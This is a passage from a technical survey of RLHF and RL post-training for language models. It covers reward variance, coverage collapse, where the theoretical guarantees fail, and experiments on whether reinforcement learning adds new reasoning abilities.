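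In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.8, APMD reached an average reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps when it reset the reference every 100 steps, and after 520 steps when it reset every 10. REINFORCE took 7,364 steps. The improvement is useful but far from exponential.

Huang and colleagues warn that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to the same collapse because it has the same optimum as the fixed-reference objective. However, the theorem covers only REINFORCE, and two methods with the same optimum can take different paths to it.

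### Accurate rewards that give a weak signal

Training can also be slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy usually writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that the gradient is small when the learned reward has low variance over responses from the current policy. They also prove that the gradient cannot quickly become large, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. If V is the initial variance averaged over the training prompts, raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes at least order V^(−1/3) units of training time. This result holds for exact gradients and very small steps, and it applies to both the learned reward and the true reward.

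If only a rare response earns a reward, the variance of the reward is almost certain to be low. For the excellent proof, V is about p, so the bound grows from order 10 at p = 0.001 to order 100 at p = 0.000001. The actual time can be much longer. If we treat the excellent and flawed proofs as two responses with separate scores and no KL penalty, raising the excellent proof's probability from p to one half takes about 1/(2p) units of time, or roughly 500 units at p = 0.001 and 500,000 at p = 0.000001.

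Variance is different from accuracy, which measures how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly. A model can rank every pair correctly while giving all common responses almost the same score. For a policy with a separate score for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. For example, an inaccurate reward model might give a high score to one good, fairly common response and the same low score to all the others. It ranks almost no pairs correctly because it ties most of them, but the policy quickly learns to give the good response. Which reward model works better also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses but similar scores to another's. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion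 parameters, training on a learned reward with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

Partial credit raises the variance of the reward, but it can also make training favour the wrong response. If a tenth of the flawed proofs are near misses with a reward of 0.8, the variance in the running example rises from 0.001 to 0.058. If we treat each group as a single response and apply no penalty, the first gradient step raises the score of the near misses 78 times as much as that of the excellent proofs. The average reward then improves quickly while the excellent proofs become less likely relative to the near misses, as in the early phase of coverage collapse.

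## How the guarantees compare with real training

The guarantees depend on assumptions about the reward, the labels, the data and the optimiser, and real training violates all of them to some degree. Some violations make a guarantee too pessimistic, while others make it too optimistic, so real training needs more comparisons than the formula gives or never reaches the guaranteed accuracy.

### Where the assumptions fail

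Most of the bounds assume that the true reward is among the learner's candidates. If the best candidate instead has a mean squared error of 0.001 on responses from the reference policy, more comparisons cannot remove that error. In the running example, an error that size is large enough for the learned reward to miss the excellent proofs entirely, so the guarantee is too optimistic. For large networks, however, the same bounds are too pessimistic, because they can require billions of comparisons, while the reward models described earlier ranked 74% to 82% of test pairs correctly after training on 10,000.

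The Bradley–Terry assumption is also optimistic. Suppose annotators choose at random one time in ten, because they rush or misread, and otherwise follow the formula. A reward gap of 1 is then estimated as 0.89 and a gap of 5 as 2.8, no matter how many labels the developers collect. With β = 0.1, the policy fitted to the 0.89 estimate writes the excellent proof 87% of the time instead of 96%.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse DPO and similar methods without assuming that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, but have to aim for a weaker target policy. For DPO, that target is the usual regularised optimum when the labels do follow Bradley–Terry. In their small experiment on summarisation preference data, a squared loss, which fits each difference in log-ratios to a fixed number, worked better than DPO's logistic loss. They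 attribute this to the logistic loss flattening at large differences.

The analysis assumes that the log-ratios of the two responses in a pair never differ by more than a fixed amount. DPO doesn't enforce this limit, and its average log-ratio in the earlier HyPO experiment was between 45 and 69 nats. A guarantee that assumes a narrow range is therefore optimistic, but widening the range to match real training may make the guarantee too loose to use.

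A sample count that assumes the reference policy wrote the compared responses can be too high or too low. Developers often mix responses from several models. If 1% of the responses come from a stronger model that writes the excellent proof half the time, the proof's share of the data rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the count is six times too high. If the responses come from an older model that wrote the proof less often than the current reference policy, the count is too low.

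Guarantees that assume exact optimisation overstate how reliably real training reaches the optimum, as coverage collapse shows. Developers also stop training early, which Agarwal and colleagues treat as restricting the learner to policies near the starting model. Stopping early can prevent over-optimisation, but it can also leave a rare, high-quality response unlikely.

Results about transfer to new prompts assume that the training prompts are independent, but real collections contain templates and near-copies. If 10,000 prompts come in groups of ten, and scores within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the prompts carry only as much information about the average score as roughly 1,800 independent ones. A guarantee that treats all 10,000 as independent is therefore optimistic.

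### Why coverage seems hopeless for long responses

A model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes multiply. If training makes every token of a response 1% more likely, a response of 1,000 tokens becomes 21,000 times as likely, and one of 5,000 tokens becomes 4 × 10²¹ times as likely. A coverage coefficient defined on whole responses therefore tends to grow exponentially with response length.

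Much of this growth can come from changes in wording. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits the KL divergence over whole texts into a part for the answers and a part for the wordings of each answer, much like the earlier split between good responses and the rest. If the reward depends only on the answer, the wording part is zero at the regularised optimum. Real training also changes the wording, so the coefficient can become very large even if the answers hardly change.

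In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics. The reward came from a program that compares the final answer with the known one, so nobody labeled preferences. They then built a hybrid that samples from the base model except where the two models' most likely next tokens differ. At those positions, it uses the trained model's choice.

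The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model, or roughly 250 in an average response of 6,217 tokens. The base model gives each of these tokens a probability of at most one half, because it gives another token a higher probability. A response with 250 of them is therefore at least 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, times as likely under the hybrid as under the base model. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model's success rate was 10.0%, more than half the hybrid's 18.4%. The base model's coverage of the hybrid thus looks far worse when measured by whole responses than by correct answers.

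Most tokens are easy to predict from those before them. In their work on the coverage principle, Chen and colleagues define an effective length that counts only the pivotal tokens, where several continuations are plausible. They show that, for a linear model that writes one token at a time, the amount of pretraining data needed for good coverage depends on this effective length rather than the full length.

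### Estimating the probability of an acceptable answer

The useful quantity for a developer is p, the total probability of all acceptable answers to a prompt. The developer can estimate p by sampling repeatedly, without knowing the probability of any particular text. If s of m responses are acceptable, the estimate is s/m, with a relative standard error of about 1/√s when p is small. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within about 20% therefore takes about 25 acceptable responses, or about 25,000 samples.

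The same samples give an unbiased estimate of pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

pass@k ≈ 1 − (ways to choose k of the m − s failures)/(ways to choose k of all m samples)

With 3 successes in 256 samples, the estimate of pass@16 is 17.7%.

Errors in checking matter more when p is small. If a checker wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a thousand, a true success rate of 0.1% looks like 0.2%. Checking only the final answer can also reward guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. An untrained model had solved seven AIME problems on which its success rate was below 5%. They set aside one ambiguous case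 and found at least one valid solution for five of the other six.

Sampling settings also affect the estimate. Yue and colleagues, like many others, make sampling less random and exclude the least likely tokens at each step. The resulting estimates apply to this restricted sampler and can miss answers that the full policy would sometimes give. For tasks without an automatic checker, people must judge each response against a fixed standard, which takes a lot of reading when p is small.

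### A bound for shifting rewards and clipped penalties

Real training differs from the theory in two more ways during the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF. The policy moves away from the responses used to train the reward model, and developers estimate the KL penalty from samples, often clipping extreme log-ratios to keep training stable. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the combined effect.

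Suppose a developer evaluates a policy on M independent prompts with R responses to each, scores them with a learned reward between 0 and 1, and clips every log-ratio to the range from −τ to τ. For a policy fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured objective differs from the true one by at most the sum of three errors:

- sampling error: (1 + 2βτ) · [√(log(4/δ)/(2M)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2MR))]
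- reward-shift error: √(C^π · v)
- clipping error: β times the average amount by which the size of the log-ratio exceeds τ

Here v is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. C^π is the average probability ratio between the trained policy's responses and the training data, as in the analysis of χPO, but it also covers changes in the mix of prompts.

Suppose a policy writes the excellent proof half the time on every prompt, with β = 0.145, τ = 10, v = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. No log-ratio exceeds 6.2, so clipping has no effect. With 10,000 prompts and one response to each, the sampling error is at most 0.12. C^π is 250, so the reward-shift error can be 0.5. With a hundred times as many prompts, the sampling error would be at most 0.012, but the reward-shift error could still be 0.5.

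New comparisons of the trained policy's own responses would reduce C^π to 1 and, for the same v, cut the reward-shift error from 0.5 to 0.03. Reducing v alone would take about 250 times as many labels to achieve the same error, if v shrinks as 1/n. Tang and colleagues recommend both more labels and labels closer to the current policy, but they do not derive how to divide a budget between them. The formula is also difficult to use because v depends on the absolute reward. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so they cannot establish that v is small.

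Their clipping rule balances sampling noise against distortion of the objective. It clips a share of responses equal to twice the bracketed term in the sampling error, or about 6% in this example. This is risky for rare responses. If the policy writes the excellent proof 5% of the time, the proof has a log-ratio of 3.9 and all other responses have one close to zero. The clipped 6% then includes the proof, so the rule sets τ at about 0.05 and almost removes the penalty on the proof, even though its probability has risen fiftyfold. The rule would also almost remove the penalty on a flawed response that the reward model overrates.

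The advice on how many responses to generate per prompt is more definite. If every response takes the same compute and a new prompt adds none, one response per prompt is best, because extra responses do not reduce the error from having too few prompts. If processing a prompt takes c times as much compute as generating a response, the best number of responses per prompt is about c^(2/3). For example, a prompt that takes eight times as much compute as a response should get four responses. Tang and colleagues also give a version that uses more responses per prompt when scores vary more within prompts than between them.

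This advice applies to measuring a policy's average score. A developer looking for rare successes needs many attempts at the same prompt, because one attempt at each of 10,000 prompts gives almost no information about p on any one of them. The sampling-error bound also grows if the developer uses the evaluation data to choose a policy, by about half when picking one of 100 saved versions.

### Changing the starting probability

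In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of coverage by changing it before training. They used one AIME problem and an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained one version on correct derivations, trained another to avoid them, and left a third unchanged. They then ran reinforcement learning with either a checkable reward for the final answer or a denser reward, in which another language model gave credit for each of five correct steps. The table gives success rates over 128 samples.

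| Training | Derivations added | Unchanged | Derivations suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Credit for intermediate steps | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that training on final answers stalls when the starting model rarely completes the solution. The first two columns fit this conclusion, but at a starting rate of 3.9%, a batch of 32 attempts would contain at least one success 72% of the time, so the learner usually had a success to reinforce.

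Results from a second task with a checkable reward, producing a particular film quotation, suggest that more than the starting probability matters. A Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters produced the quotation 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards, although it started at almost the same probability as the model that stalled at 10.2% on the AIME problem. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters went from 0.5% to 10%. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples and did not learn it, but it reached 100% when earlier fine-tuning had raised its starting rate to 43%. The starting probability therefore mattered more than the model's size.

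The denser reward helped most on the AIME problem, but it depended on a detailed account of the correct solution. Clay and colleagues also trained and tested on the same problem, so the result shows how easily the model could learn that solution, not its general mathematical ability.

### Different effects at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters

In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) measured how often a model solved a problem within many attempts, before and after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on a checkable reward. They tested it on four sets of 30 competition problems.

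| Qwen3 model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, before | 8.0% | 25.6% | 51.2% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, after | 10.4% | 27.1% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion parameters, before | 14.4% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| 4 billion parameters, after | 22.9% | 45.2% | 64.2% |

Training lowered pass@256 for the smaller model by between three and four problems out of 120 and left it almost unchanged for the larger one, with a difference of about one problem. Each result comes from a single trained model. Dilkes and colleagues explain the larger model's result by the limit on response length, which was about 4,000 tokens. The share of its responses that ran past the limit fell from 21.6% before training to 1.2% afterwards, so some of the gain may come from responses finishing within the limit.

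The prompt also changes a model's apparent ability. Adding general advice, such as to look for symmetry, raised the untrained smaller model's pass@256 to 54.4% but lowered the larger one's to 55.8%. Because these effects depend so much on size and setup, measurements on small models cannot set a limit for frontier systems, which are much larger and have far more training.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

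Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing solutions more frequent. The experiments in this dispute use checkable rewards, so they test exploration and optimisation more directly than they test learning from preferences.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. The base model gives almost every response some positive probability, so any success can count as something it could already produce. The practical test is whether a problem goes from unsolved to solved within a realistic number of attempts. An average success rate can hide such changes. Suppose a base model solves each problem on 5% of attempts, while the trained model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Training has raised pass@1 from 5% to 50% but lowered pass@64 from 96% to 50%.

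Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing across several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version could.

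*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a similar result for easier problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely next token, but solved them after training. With random sampling, the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Clay and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards on 100 mathematical prompts, and its test accuracy still rose. The rewards carried no information about which answers were correct, so training must have strengthened behavior the model already had. The same training cut an OLMo 3 model's accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%.

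With rewards of 0 and 1, the regularised optimum raises the chance of success on every prompt where that chance starts above zero, so pass@k should rise for every k. The observed decline at many attempts must therefore come from finite samples, shared weights or the optimiser. Yue and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with β = 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is further evidence that a weak penalty towards a fixed reference does not preserve coverage in practice.

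In *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) trace one cause to how GRPO gives credit. Every correct response in a group gets the same credit, so a method that appears ten times gets ten times as much in total as one that appears once. In a simple model where each method has its own score, one training step changes the log-odds between two correct methods in proportion to the difference in their counts. Common methods therefore become more likely relative to rare ones even though their rewards are equal, whereas the regularised optimum would keep their original odds.

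Their alternative, ExPPO, gives more credit to less likely responses when successes are rare, and less to common ones when successes are plentiful. They tested a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on four mathematics benchmarks, allowing between 4 and 16 attempts per problem. The average share of problems solved was 44.9% before training, 38.1% after GRPO and 46.1% after ExPPO. ExPPO's small gain over the starting model is within the variation between repeated tests, but the difference between the two methods is clear. On puzzles with several correct answers, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters found an average of 5.4 different answers in 128 attempts after GRPO and 6.0 after ExPPO, with about 98% of responses correct in both cases.

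Training does more than concentrate probability on what the base model already prefers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such concentration could explain the gains by sampling whole responses from their untrained model in proportion to the fourth power of the probability it assigned them. This raised accuracy on an easier benchmark but gave no consistent gain on AIME problems. Their hybrid recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in pass@1, while forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The useful changes can therefore be few, and they need not reduce variety as much as ordinary training does. But the hybrid has to run both models at every step, so the comparison is based on equal numbers of attempts, not equal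 amounts of computation.

Other experiments have found larger gains. Jin and colleagues trained a Phi-3.5-mini model to predict what Python programs do. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of problems it solved at least once from 32% to 86%, and the accuracy of single responses from 7% to 75%. *S3AC* (2026) reports that 1,600 training steps raised the share of correct answers among a 35-billion-parameter model's responses longer than 24,000 tokens from 5.0% to 61.8%. Neither result rules out that the starting model could succeed with many more attempts, and in the second case training may also have changed which problems got long responses.

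Clay and colleagues report that the unchanged model started with a 3.9% success rate on the AIME problem, at which it would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts 99% of the time. Their success with step-by-step credit is therefore not evidence for their claim that training can create behaviour with almost no support in the base model. The version that had learned to avoid the derivations never solved the problem with either reward, although it did learn some of the intermediate steps with step-by-step credit.

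The strongest evidence that training can make new problems solvable comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the limits of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, a teacher supplied worked solutions to ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it did not solve in 256. The model learned from these solutions and then trained with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points over the base models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

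The comparison does not separate the effect of the worked solutions from that of the later training. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tried. In both cases, the successful method added solutions from outside the model, which reinforcement learning on the model's own samples cannot do. Cai and colleagues needed at most 60 such solutions per model.
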